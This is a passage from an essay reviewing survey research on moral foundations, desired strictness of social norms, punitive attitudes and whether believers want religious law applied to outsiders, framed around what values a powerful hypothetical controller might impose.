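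This is 57% of a fairly small amount, however, because norms differ far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere agree, for example, that one should not shout in a job interview. In the researchers' model, each extra point on the dilemma score is associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive. The full gap between Ethiopia and Sweden is roughly 0.9 points on the six-step scale.

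Some participants also chose whether the main problem with each act was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The researchers treat vulgarity as a purity concern and inconsiderateness as a care concern. Societies at the two ends of the dilemma scale agreed almost perfectly on which acts are vulgar (a correlation of .96) and closely on which are inconsiderate (.92). But group-minded societies were especially strict about vulgar acts, while societies that put individuals first were comparatively strict about inconsiderate ones, such as laughing out loud in a library.

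A morality of care also leads to rules, but about different things. A controller who cared mainly about preventing harm might leave clothing and kissing unregulated but set detailed rules about noise, insults or risky driving.

The researchers could compare their ratings of 12 of the behaviours with those Gelfand's team had collected about 20 years earlier. Norms had loosened overall, but by only 0.03 points in the main analysis of 22 societies. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in nearly all. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most.

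The researchers had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable as purity became less important, but it became less acceptable. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of upsetting others, which would turn a purity rule into a care rule. If they are right, a society can lose interest in purity and still forbid some of the same things for a new reason. The data cover only two points in time, so they cannot show whether this was a steady trend.

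None of the 15 behaviours concerns worship, political opinion or marriage, the areas where imposed uniformity would do the most damage. In Kuwait, to satisfy ethics reviewers, the researchers left out flirting, kissing and the items about breaking a religious rule or a strong tradition. The samples were convenience samples, mostly of young people, and the dilemmas only partly meet the standard of measurement invariance.

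### Students who want a stricter Italy

A pattern between countries need not hold between the people who live in them. Suppose centuries of invasion made some countries both more group-minded and stricter. National averages for binding values and strictness would then correlate strongly, even if, within each country, people with strong binding values wanted no stricter rules than their neighbours did.

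*The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* (Di Santo, Gelfand and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of individuals. Italian university students answered the older moral foundations questionnaire and then completed nine statements about their country on a nine-point scale. One statement began "Social norms in my country are", and the answers ran from "too rigid" to "too flexible", so a higher score meant that the student wanted a tighter Italy.

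A correlation is easier to picture as a share of people. If both measures follow a bell curve, then among people above the median on binding values, the share also above the median in wanting strictness is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. This share is 50% with no correlation and 100% with a perfect one.

| Study | Students | Correlation between binding values and wanting strictness | Share above the median in wanting strictness, among those above the median on binding values |
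|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 332 | .27 | 59% |
| Second study | 111 | .50 | 67% |
| Second study, two months later | 111 | .54 | 68% |
| Third study | 285 | .32 | 60% |

So among students with above-average binding values, about a third to two-fifths want less strictness than the typical student. Knowing that someone cares a lot about loyalty, authority and purity helps predict whether they want strict norms, but the prediction will often be wrong.

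The worry is about a controller more extreme than this. Someone two standard deviations above average on binding values scores higher than about 98% of people. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the chance that this person is above the median in wanting strictness is about 71% if the correlation is .27 and about 88% if it is .50. These figures are extrapolations, since the studies included very few such people, and the relationship may not stay linear at the extremes.

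Care and fairness were much more weakly linked to wanting strictness, with correlations between .10 and .17 for the two combined. Di Santo and colleagues also held care and fairness constant, along with age, gender and political orientation, and binding values still predicted the wish for a tighter country. This is a step towards measuring priority, because it tests whether, among students who care equally about individuals, those who care more about the group want more strictness. The researchers did not adjust for religiosity or an authoritarian predisposition, either of which could be the real cause.

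Across all 728 students, the average correlation with wanting strict rules was .36 for authority, .33 for purity and .24 for loyalty. Some of the link with authority probably comes from overlap between the questions. One item is about obeying a commanding officer out of duty even when one disagrees, and agreeing with that partly overlaps with calling the country's norms too flexible.

A further analysis of the pooled data entered all five foundations at once. Authority still predicted a wish for strictness, and fairness did so almost as strongly. Purity was only just a predictor, and loyalty was not one. Di Santo and colleagues advise caution because the foundations overlap so much, and fairness had almost no link with a wish for strictness when analysed alone. They sensibly suggest that fairness might matter because people who want equal treatment need rules that everyone follows.

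Among students who gave the same answers about strictness at the start, those with stronger binding values wanted stricter norms two months later. This makes it unlikely that binding values and the wish for strictness were correlated only because students in a passing stern mood endorsed obedience and complained about lax norms on the same day. The follow-up does not establish cause, and because the researchers measured moral values only at the start, they could not check whether wanting strict norms leads people to adopt binding values.

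#### The part that threat plays

The third study drew on Gelfand's idea that danger makes societies tight. Students rated their concern about seven threats to Italy: economic crisis, unemployment, international conflict, terrorism, immigration, political instability and the coronavirus. The hypothesis was that threat strengthens people's concern for the group, and that this concern makes them want strict norms.

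The estimates fit that account. Each extra point of perceived threat, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a score 0.167 points higher on binding values. Each extra point on binding values was associated with a score 0.265 points higher on the wish for strictness. Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of 0.044. A student who moved from the bottom to the top of the threat scale would want about a quarter of a point more strictness through binding values, on a nine-point scale. Perceived threat was also associated with higher scores for care and fairness, but those scores did not predict a wish for strictness.

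Di Santo and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which binding values make people see more threats and those threats make them want strictness. That effect was 0.030 and not statistically significant. But it was close to the figure for the original order, and the students answered everything in one sitting, so the study can hardly settle whether the values or the perceived threats come first.

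The figure of 0.265 is calculated with perceived threat held constant, so among students who saw equal danger, those who valued the group more still tended to want a stricter Italy. If the same is true of rulers, a controller with no enemies would still have some motive to impose strict rules.

The students in these studies were also judging Italy, which is close to the international average for tightness. The typical student scored between 5.6 and 6.1, a little above the midpoint of 5, and so wanted a slightly stricter country. A Malaysian student with the same values might find Malaysia strict enough already and score lower. The answer "too flexible" also doesn't show which norms a student had in mind, so someone tired of litter and tax evasion could give the same answer as someone who wants to close gay bars.

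### From disapproval to punishment

A person can call an act inappropriate without wanting anyone to do anything about it. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 22,863 people, most of them students, about how a bystander should respond to such acts. The main scenarios were an animation of someone using up a shared resource and four acts that are out of place: listening to headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the movies. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid the person in future or do nothing.

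People rated doing nothing highest in 31 of the 57 countries and an angry remark highest in the other 26. The more inappropriate people found an act, the more acceptable they found it to confront, avoid or gossip about the person responsible. So disapproval does increase the wish to punish, but many people are content to let minor offences go.

Tight societies did not want more of every sanction. The table shows how ratings of each sanction correlate with tightness and with how justifiable people in a country consider homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide. The ratings of physical confrontation come from two scenes. In one, a character confronts another for using up the shared resource, and in the other, a man turns aggressive towards someone who has insulted his mother.

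| Response | Correlation with tightness | Correlation with accepting homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Physical confrontation | .50 | −.76 |
| Avoiding the person | .37 | −.54 |
| An angry remark | −.05 | −.22 |
| Gossip | −.16 | .54 |
| Doing nothing | −.30 | .44 |

People in tight countries approved more of force and shunning, but no more of angry remarks. In countries that accept homosexuality and divorce, people thought gossip more appropriate and force much less appropriate. People everywhere have ways of enforcing norms, and the harsher ones have more support where norms are strong and attitudes to sex and family are traditional.

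Eriksson and colleagues did not measure moral foundations, but the 90-society survey can fill part of the gap. In that survey, the dilemma scores correlated at .90 with accepting homosexuality, abortion and divorce. If that figure and the −.76 in the table both held in the same set of countries, the correlation between putting individuals first and approving of physical confrontation would have to lie between −.40 and −.97. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked slightly different questions. But it would be surprising if group-minded societies were no more tolerant of force.

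It would be harder to show that their values are the reason. Approval of physical confrontation was also higher in poorer countries (a correlation of −.67 with median income) and in those with less equality between men and women (−.72), and Eriksson and colleagues warn that all these features tend to occur together. Perceived threats to society, which partly explained the results of the Italian study, had almost no link with approval of physical confrontation (.12). A later analysis of the same survey, *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (2024), linked judgements of informal sanctions to both anger and disgust, especially in societies that value individual autonomy. Disgust can therefore make people punitive even in societies where purity has little official standing.

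A controller would have courts and prisons, or machines that did their work. Silver (2017), in *Moral Foundations, Intuitions of Justice, and the Intricacies of Punitive Sentiment*, asked 915 American adults for their views on policies such as the death penalty and mandatory minimum sentences. They also chose a sentence for each of nine acts, from no punishment to life in prison. Three acts, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, hurt an individual. Another three, such as publishing government secrets, hurt the group. The last three violated bodily purity: consensual sex with one's own 20-year-old daughter, smoking crack cocaine, and oral sex with a stranger for money.

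Silver expected people with binding values to be harsher towards offenders in general and people who value care and fairness to be more lenient. For particular acts, however, Silver expected the pattern to depend on the victim. Care and fairness would go with long sentences for robbery, loyalty and authority with long sentences for treachery, and purity with long sentences for the last three acts. The answers fell into these three groups, and different foundations shaped harshness in each, as Silver had expected.

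Of the questions in this research, those about purity offences come closest to testing whether people would punish conduct that harms nobody else, but they don't test it well. Drug use and paid sex are already crimes in most of the United States, so a respondent who chose a prison term may only have been endorsing existing law. In the incest question, many people who would jail the father are probably worried about harm to the daughter, whatever the question says about consent. A survey about eating forbidden food or leaving a religion would be a better test.

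*Why are conservatives more punitive than liberals?* (2017) adds that studies which ignore moral foundations may overstate how much conservatism itself makes people punitive. According to Di Santo and colleagues' summary, the paper proposes that people with binding values want harsher punishment because they see a crime as an attack on society as well as on its victim. This reasoning could extend to private behaviour. Someone who thinks a neighbour's drug use or heresy injures the whole community has a reason to punish it even if nobody has complained.

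Wang, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge*, first asked 299 people about revenge in general. Those with stronger binding values supported it more, and those with stronger individualizing values (concern for harm and fairness) supported it less. The pattern reversed in a second study, which asked 852 people about a victim of sexual assault who takes revenge. People with individualizing values tended to justify the revenge and hold the attacker responsible, while people with binding values tended to blame the victim for retaliating.

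Wang and colleagues had predicted the reversal because they thought people who value purity may see a victim of sexual assault as tainted, and the revenge as further proof of it. Respect for authority could also contribute, since a victim who retaliates has bypassed the police and the courts. On either account, binding values affect who people think deserves punishment, as well as making them want more of it. A ruler who judged this way might be harder on a woman who took revenge than on the man who had attacked her.

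## Checking whether the rules are meant for everyone

The Italian students were judging Italy, and the Americans who chose prison terms were sentencing other Americans. Neither group had to decide how to treat people abroad or neighbours of a different faith. The third claim is that people who put binding values first want their rules to apply to these outsiders too. If they don't want this, a controller who shared their values might treat one community harshly and leave the rest of the world alone.

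### Members, residents and everyone

A rule can bind the members of a community wherever they live. Jewish dietary law, for example, forbids Jews to eat pork but doesn't apply to anyone else. Other rules, such as a national ban on alcohol, bind everyone in a territory whatever they believe. A rule can also bind all human beings, which is how most people think of the rule against murder.

A rule for all residents becomes a rule for all people when one controller's territory is the whole planet, but a rule for members only stays limited to members however much power its holder gains. So whether believers want religious law to apply to every citizen or only to fellow believers is a better guide to the danger than how strict they want the law to be.

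Even a rule that applies to everyone need not make people alike, since it can give different duties to a priest, a soldier and a widow, as the ethic of community does. Similarly, if loyalty means that everyone ought to honour their own flag, people in different countries ought to honour different flags.

People who disapprove of an act do not always want to stop it, so a good test of a rule's scope needs separate questions about whether the act is wrong elsewhere and whether anyone should stop it there.

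### Widows in Bhubaneswar and Chicago

*Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) is the founding study of this subject. It draws on about 600 interviews with adults and with children aged five to thirteen. The interviewees came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, the temple town that Haidt later visited, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago.

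The interviews covered 39 acts. Some involved harm or injustice, and others broke local rules about food, clothing or the roles of men and women, such as a widow eating fish. The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and whether it would also be wrong in a society where people did it all the time. Someone who sees a rule as a convention will accept that other societies can do without it, much as British drivers accept that the French drive on the right.

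All the Indian groups treated the rules about food, clothing and sex roles as moral obligations for everyone, while the Americans considered some of them conventions. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention, because they saw the social order as a moral order.

This seems to support the third claim, since a community with elaborate purity rules thought those rules held everywhere. But many of the duties applied only to people of one caste, sex or stage of life, and someone can believe that a widow in Chicago is wrong to eat fish and still not want to stop her.

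Elliot Turiel and two colleagues argued that the Indians and the Americans had not been judging the same act. As *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) explains their objection, people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, and that she will act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. The Americans heard only a story about a widow eating fish. Both groups might agree that it is wrong to hurt a husband but disagree about the effects of eating fish. If so, the rule applies wherever the believer expects the harm, but it should lapse if the believer stops expecting it. Turiel's group also noted that other researchers had found far more conventional thinking among Americans, so the wording of the interviews may have pushed people in both cities towards moral judgements.

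### Harmless acts in Brazil and Philadelphia

Haidt and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. Besides the flag and the dog, they used stories about a son who breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week, a brother and sister who secretly kiss passionately, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. They asked whether anyone was harmed so that they could check the results after excluding answers from people who saw a victim.

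The participants came from Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in Brazil's prosperous south, and Recife in its poorer northeast. There were 30 people for each combination of city, age group and social class. The higher-class adults were all university students. The children did not hear the story about the chicken.

One question, on enforcement, was whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way". Another, on scope, described two foreign countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The table gives the average for adults across the five stories.

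| Adults | Would stop or punish the person | Would condemn the custom abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% |

In all three cities, poorer adults applied their rules to foreign countries about two-thirds of the time, and students did this much less often. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who had called the act both offensive and harmless. Many of the surveys on strictness relied on students, so they probably understate how widely ordinary people apply their rules.

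Together, the two questions give four possible answers:

| | Would stop or punish the person | Would leave the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Would condemn the custom abroad | 43% | 14% |
| Would accept the custom abroad | 12% | 31% |

The numbers in parentheses are percentages of all the answers that adults and children gave to the harmless stories. When people condemned the custom everywhere, they also wanted someone to stop or punish the person in about 75% of cases (43 out of 57). When they accepted the custom abroad, they wanted this in only 28% of cases (12 out of 43). Believing that a rule is universal is closely connected with wanting to enforce it, though about a quarter of the time people who condemned the custom everywhere did not want anyone to stop or punish the person.

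The pattern also varied from story to story. Among poorer adults in Recife, 87% condemned breaking the graveside promise in any country, but only 57% wanted anyone to stop or punish the son. Philadelphia students, the most permissive group, showed the reverse pattern with the kissing siblings, as 57% would have intervened but only 17% would have condemned a country where siblings often did this.

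In the groups that moralized most, whether people would condemn an act abroad matched whether they would be bothered to see it in 70% of cases, but matched whether they thought it harmed anyone in 56%. People who judge this way may not see proof that a foreign custom is harmless as much of a reason to tolerate it.

On comparable stories, children condemned the foreign custom 69% of the time, against 39% for adults, even though the interviewers had told the children in a warm-up that it is fine for countries to have some different customs. Perhaps people start out thinking that their rules apply everywhere and learn only later, and to different degrees, that some are local.

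The study's participants decided whether to stop a person in a story and whether a foreign custom was bad, but not whether anyone should stop the foreigners, which is the question that matters most for the third claim. Someone who gave the strictest possible answers might still think that other countries should run their own affairs.

### Whether sharia should bind non-Muslims

Polls about religious law come closer to that question. Sharia, or Islamic law, gives guidance on nearly every part of a Muslim's life, including marriage, inheritance, contracts and crime. For *The World’s Muslims* (2013), Pew Research Center asked Muslims whether they favoured making sharia the official law of their country, and asked those who did whether it should apply only to Muslims or to all citizens.

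Pew asked supporters of sharia in 21 countries whether it should apply to everyone. Fewer than half said it should in 16 of those countries, including Morocco (29%). The exceptions were Egypt (74%), Kyrgyzstan (62%), Afghanistan (61%), Jordan (58%) and Indonesia (50%).

These percentages leave out Muslims who do not want sharia as official law. Multiplying the percentages from the two questions gives the share of all Muslims in a country who want sharia for everyone.

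| Country | Want sharia as official law | Of these, would apply it to all citizens | Share of all Muslims who want sharia for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Iraq | 91% | 38% | 35% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 29% |
| Thailand | 77% | 24% | 18% |
| Russia | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 2% |

The questions in Thailand and Russia were only about mainly Muslim areas. Elsewhere, the gap between the first and last columns shows how many more Muslims want religious law than want it for everyone. In Pakistan the gap is 55 percentage points, but the 29% of Muslims who want religious law for everyone are still tens of millions of people.

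Doubt about their faith does not explain why believers limit the rules to themselves. In all but a handful of the 39 countries in the wider survey, Pew Research Center found that most Muslims considered Islam the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven. Many of them saw no conflict between this belief and other people's freedom of worship. Three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims told Pew that non-Muslims in their country were very free to practise their religion, and 96% of those who thought so called it a good thing.

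Every few years, interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people of all faiths in dozens of countries whether they agree that "the only acceptable religion is my religion". Agreement is not a clear measure of intolerance, and a question about the one true faith has the same weakness. A believer might agree because no other religion would be acceptable for them or their children, or because they think no other religion should exist, and only the second reason supports the third claim.

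People who would not apply sharia to non-Muslims may still favour severe punishment for Muslims who leave Islam. Pew Research Center found that in Pakistan, only 34% of sharia's supporters would apply it to non-Muslims, but 76% favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam. In Indonesia, 50% would apply sharia to all citizens, but only 18% favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam. Support for it was highest in Egypt, at 86%, and lowest in Kazakhstan, at 4%.

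The wish to control outsiders is evidently separate from the wish to stop members from leaving. A controller with the typical views of sharia's supporters in Pakistan would let a Hindu remain a Hindu but might execute a Muslim who converted to Hinduism.

People also mean different things by sharia. Among those who want it as official law, at least half in 17 of 20 countries would let religious judges decide family and property disputes. In only 10 of the 20 do at least half support punishments such as whipping or cutting off the hands of thieves, and in only six do at least half support executing converts from Islam.

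### Christian, Hindu and Buddhist majorities

Religious law concerns people of other faiths too, although pollsters have asked Muslims about it in the most detail. For *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025) at the same organisation put similar questions to nearly 55,000 people in 36 countries in early 2024. They asked how much influence the sacred text of the country's historically predominant religion should have on its laws. People who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" were then asked whether the text or the will of the people should have more influence when the two conflict. In Buddhist countries the question was about dharma, the Buddha's teaching, and in India it was about Hindu teachings.

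| Country | Text or teaching | It should prevail | The will of the people should prevail | It should have little or no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Quran | 77% | 15% | 3% |
| Indonesia | Quran | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Kenya | Bible | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Ghana | Bible | 54% | 10% | 28% |
| Brazil | Bible | 53% | 10% | 32% |
| India | Hindu teachings | 37% | 41% | 12% |
| Philippines | Bible | 37% | 45% | 18% |
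| United States | Bible | 28% | 19% | 51% |
| Turkey | Quran | 17% | 23% | 56% |
| Sri Lanka | Buddhist dharma | 17% | 42% | 34% |
| Thailand | Buddhist dharma | 15% | 56% | 28% |
| Sweden | Bible | 3% | 6% | 87% |

A country's wealth predicts these answers better than its main religion, which is a poor guide. Kenyans are nearly as willing to put the Bible above the will of the people as Indonesians are to put the Quran above it, and Turks are less willing than Americans to put scripture first. Majorities in most of the middle-income countries want the local religious text to shape the law, while majorities in most of the high-income countries do not. Sri Lanka and Thailand are middle-income exceptions, where Buddhists favor the will of the people by a wide margin.

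National laws usually bind everyone, but results from Nigeria suggest some caution about concluding from these figures that over half of Kenyans and Brazilians want to impose the Bible on people who don't believe in it. When Silver and colleagues asked Nigerians about both the Bible and the Quran, 68% of Muslims said that the Quran should override the will of the people, and 43% said the same about the Bible. Since these add up to 111%, at least 11% must have given both answers. It would be hard to give both scriptures final authority over one law for everybody, so these Muslims may have had separate laws for each community in mind, or they may simply have wanted religion of some kind to guide the state. Nigerian Christians were less even-handed, with 49% giving the Bible priority over the will of the people and 14% giving the Quran priority.

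Silver and colleagues also counted "religious nationalists", meaning followers of the country's main religion who take a strongly religious position on all four of these points:

1. Belonging to that religion is very important to being truly part of the nation.
2. It is very important that the country's leader shares their religious beliefs.
3. The sacred text should have at least a fair amount of influence on the law.
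4. The text should prevail when it conflicts with the will of the people.

By this definition, religious nationalists are a minority everywhere. They make up 46% of adults in Indonesia, 45% in Bangladesh, 38% in Malaysia and 32% in Kenya. The figure is 17% in Peru, 13% in Brazil, 9% in both Greece and Israel, 6% in the United States, and below 1% in Germany and Sweden.

Even American religious nationalists do not all want coercion. 53% of them think the federal government should declare Christianity the official religion, and another 40% think it should promote Christian values without making Christianity official. Either policy could amount to no more than official favour, the mildest of the four degrees of imposition, although a law that follows the Bible against the voters' wishes could go much further.

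Some answers suggest that people want their own group to have higher status more than they want others to convert. In Thailand, 61% say that being Buddhist is very important to being truly Thai, and 56% in Sri Lanka say the same about being truly Sri Lankan, but few people in either country would let dharma overrule the voters. Many who tie nationality to Buddhism may regard a Muslim neighbour as less than a full member of the nation without caring whether that neighbour converts.

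None of these polls measured moral foundations, so they show how far believers extend religious law, but not whether the people with the strongest binding values extend it furthest. Two findings give an indirect reason to expect that they do. In India, 27% of people who pray daily are religious nationalists, compared with 17% of those who pray less often, and Saroglou and Craninx found that religious people value purity more than others do. But religious nationalism and valuing purity need not be linked to each other just because both are linked to religiosity. Someone could value purity highly while seeing it as a discipline only for their own community.

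### When a law for one's own group meets unwilling members

In some countries, Silver and colleagues asked Muslims about making sharia the official law for Muslims. Support was 93% in Malaysia, 90% in Bangladesh, 88% in Indonesia, 76% in Nigeria, 46% in Israel and 32% in Turkey. About a decade earlier, Pew had asked about making sharia the law of the whole country, and support was 86% in Malaysia, 82% in Bangladesh and 72% in Indonesia. The difference is consistent with some people wanting religious law only for fellow believers, though opinions could also have changed between the surveys.

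A law like this is mostly harmless to outsiders, but the community's own members disagree about it. Among Jews in Israel, 34% want halakha, or traditional Jewish law, to be the state law for Jews, and 59% are against it. About nine in ten ultra-Orthodox and other religious Jews support the idea. Among secular Jews, 4% support it and 70% strongly oppose it.

Halakha covers prayer, work, food, dress and dealings between Jews and non-Jews. If the state enforced it only on Jews, a secular Jew in Tel Aviv would have to keep the Sabbath, though Muslims and Christians would not. To that person, the rule would be as much an imposition as one that applied to everyone.

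### Conversion or separate laws: the Ottoman millets

A ruler with strong binding values may require everyone to join the ruler's faith or way of life. In 1492, for example, the Spanish monarchs in effect gave the Jews of Spain a choice between baptism and exile. Such a ruler can instead rank communities and leave each of them its own law, as the Ottoman Empire did for centuries.

The Ottoman sultans were Muslims who ruled over large numbers of Christians and Jews. They recognized certain religious communities, later known as millets. The main ones were the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews. Each had its own religious leaders, who answered to the sultan and ran courts, schools and charities. An Orthodox couple seeking a divorce went to a church court, and a Jewish family disputing a marriage contract went to a rabbi. Disputes between a Muslim and a non-Muslim went to an Islamic court,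 as did most serious crimes. Christians and Jews could also take their own disputes there, and many did. Historians doubt that the arrangement was this tidy before the nineteenth century, but the general practice is much older.

Some Muslim writers defend the same principle today. The blogger snmhanif, in *Understanding the Sharia*, describes classical sharia as a system in which each faith community followed its own religious law, under a thin layer of public law that protected life and property. Support for strict rules can also go with limits on whom they cover. Islamweb's *Applying the law of Allaah*, a religious ruling published online, blames rising crime on the failure to apply sharia's penal code, but it restricts most of the code to Muslim citizens and exempts non-Muslims unless they choose to go to an Islamic court.

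*The Sharia Problem with Sharia Legislation* argues that modern campaigns to have parliaments enact sharia follow the European model of the nation-state rather than the way Muslims governed before colonial rule. If this is right, the demand for one code may come less from loyalty, authority and purity values than from a modern assumption that a state has one law for everybody. Secular rulers share that assumption, so a controller of any moral outlook might act on it.

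Restraint can also rest on a bargain. Christianity Today (2023) interviewed an Indonesian Muslim leader who said that Muslims can fully practise sharia in private matters such as prayer and almsgiving, but not at the national level, because Indonesia is a democracy. He recalled that Muslims, Christians, Hindus and Buddhists sat at the same table when the state was being formed, and that the Muslims accepted Pancasila, the national creed, which does not make Islam the state religion. The Ottomans also had practical reasons for restraint, since non-Muslims paid taxes and were too numerous to convert easily. A controller who needed nobody's agreement or taxes would have only a principled belief in separate laws as a reason for restraint.

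Under the millet system, a rabbi in Salonica, an Armenian priest in Istanbul and a Muslim judge in Damascus worshipped differently and lived under different family laws, and the state did not generally try to make them alike. The communities brought their own traditions with them, so the system also differed from a single social order in which the ruler assigns everyone a role. The worst exception was the levy of Christian boys. For some three centuries, officials took boys from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators.

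The arrangement could be oppressive even when it worked as intended. Non-Muslims paid a special tax, and at various times the authorities restricted their clothing, their weapons and the building of new churches. A Muslim who became a Christian could be put to death until 1844, when the sultan gave up such executions under European pressure. A Christian who had lost their faith still needed a church to marry. Atheists, new sects and many couples of mixed faith had no recognized community to turn to.

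Communities with separate laws can also share the same prohibition. If every recognized community forbids homosexuality, a gay man faces that prohibition whichever one he joins. A controller who restored something like the millets could therefore preserve the world's religions and still impose one rule about sex on everybody.

Separate laws for each community protect different ways of life if anyone may move to another community or live outside all of them under a civil law. Without that freedom, each community imposes one way of life, on a smaller scale, on those who were born into it and want to leave. The Pakistani answers about converts show that many people who would exempt outsiders from their rules would not allow their own members to leave.

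## Separating these values from authoritarianism and moral certainty

People with strong binding values tend to want stricter norms, but those values may not be why they want to impose norms on others. A man who cannot bear disagreement might praise loyalty because it keeps people quiet, and support harsh laws for the same reason. His score on a loyalty scale would then predict his support for harsh laws, even though valuing loyalty didn't cause it.

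Whether these values cause the danger or are only a marker of it hardly matters for a forecast about large numbers of people, since a marker can predict as well as a cause. It does matter for a single controller, about whom one might know much more than a questionnaire score. If the danger comes from intolerance of difference, a controller who cares little about purity but cannot stand dissent is more dangerous than one who reveres elders and temples but is at ease with strangers' customs.

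### The critics' case

The critics rely on two measures that are older than moral foundations theory. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authorities, conformity to convention and hostility towards people who break with it. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. In 2014 the psychologists Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi reported that authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity, and that liberals' higher scores on care and fairness went with a weaker preference for group dominance. They also found that people who scored high on loyalty, authority and purity were more hostile to groups such as undocumented immigrants and Muslims, and they questioned whether researchers should count these values as moral.

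*Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) reports a similar division. People with stronger binding values tended to prefer conformity and believe the world is dangerous, while those with stronger individualizing values tended to prefer equality.

In *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, Morris and Stewart (2022) asked 157 Americans about their moral foundations, authoritarianism and feelings towards immigrants. Each extra point on binding values was associated with feelings that were 0.67 points more negative on a nine-point scale. Among people who were equally authoritarian, the figure fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant, so authoritarianism accounted for about four-fifths of the link between binding values and negative feelings. A second study, which asked 388 people about Mexican Americans, found the same pattern.

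The result is less decisive than it looks, because the published *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.4 either side of 0.12. The data are therefore compatible with no remaining link, or with one three-quarters as strong as the original. The two scales also overlap, since both include questions about respect for authority and tradition. Morris and Stewart's figures imply a correlation of about .75 between them. If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed above for the Italian students, about 23% of people with above-average binding values would have below-average authoritarianism. Those are the people who could show what binding values do on their own, but a sample of 157 would contain fewer than 20 of them.

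The arithmetic also cannot show which trait comes first. If authoritarianism makes people endorse binding values and also makes them dislike immigrants, 0.12 is the better estimate of what the values contribute. If binding values make people authoritarian, the values account for the full 0.67, because they work through authoritarianism. Morris and Stewart favour the second order and report that it fits their data better than the reverse, but their participants answered everything in one sitting, so the data cannot establish which trait came first.

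When Morris and Stewart added perceived threat to the analysis, authoritarianism no longer made a separate contribution either. Some of the threat items, such as one about immigrants raising the tax burden, are close to complaints about immigrants, so they were likely to predict dislike of them. The second study reduced this problem by asking about threat from immigrants in general and then about attitudes to Mexican Americans.

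### The wish for certainty

Other critics look for motives behind both the values and the authoritarianism. In *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that people adopt beliefs partly because they meet psychological needs. For example, someone who finds uncertainty painful might value obedience because it settles arguments.

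They measured the need for closure (a dislike of uncertain situations), the need for cognition (an enjoyment of hard thinking), fear of death, and empathy. The table shows how each correlated with binding values.

| Trait | 225 New York students | 249 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | .35 | .18 |
| Need for cognition | −.32 | −.19 |
| Fear of death | .28 | .16 |
| Empathy | .07 | −.10 |

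Together, the four traits explained 21% of the variation in binding values among the students but only 8% in the online sample, where fear of death no longer contributed separately. Empathy was the strongest predictor of care and fairness in both groups. People who dislike uncertainty tend to hold binding values, but this explains only a small part of the variation in how strongly people hold them. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues state that they did not test causation.

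Events might offer a better test than questionnaires. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite surveys in which people interviewed shortly after the London bombings of July 2005 endorsed loyalty more, and fairness less, than people interviewed shortly before. But Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*, questioned the same 237 Americans before and after the pandemic began and found no systematic change in any moral foundation, even among those who felt most threatened by the virus. Danger in general apparently does not push people towards binding values, though an attack on their country may.

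### The reply from moral foundations theory

Haidt and Graham rejected this type of explanation in 2007, before most of these studies. In their view, it breeds contempt for conservatives and overlooks principles that conservatives consider moral, such as loyalty to one's group and respect for one's superiors. More broadly, they are pluralists. *Moral Foundations Theory*, a chapter that sets out their approach, cites Aristotle and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin as forerunners who recognized many moral ideals and did not try to reduce them to one.

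The critics answer that believing one's motives are moral does not make them moral. That is correct, but it is also true of motives based on care and fairness. A value is also not discredited by having a psychological origin. If empathic people care more about suffering, nobody concludes that this concern is merely a symptom of empathy.

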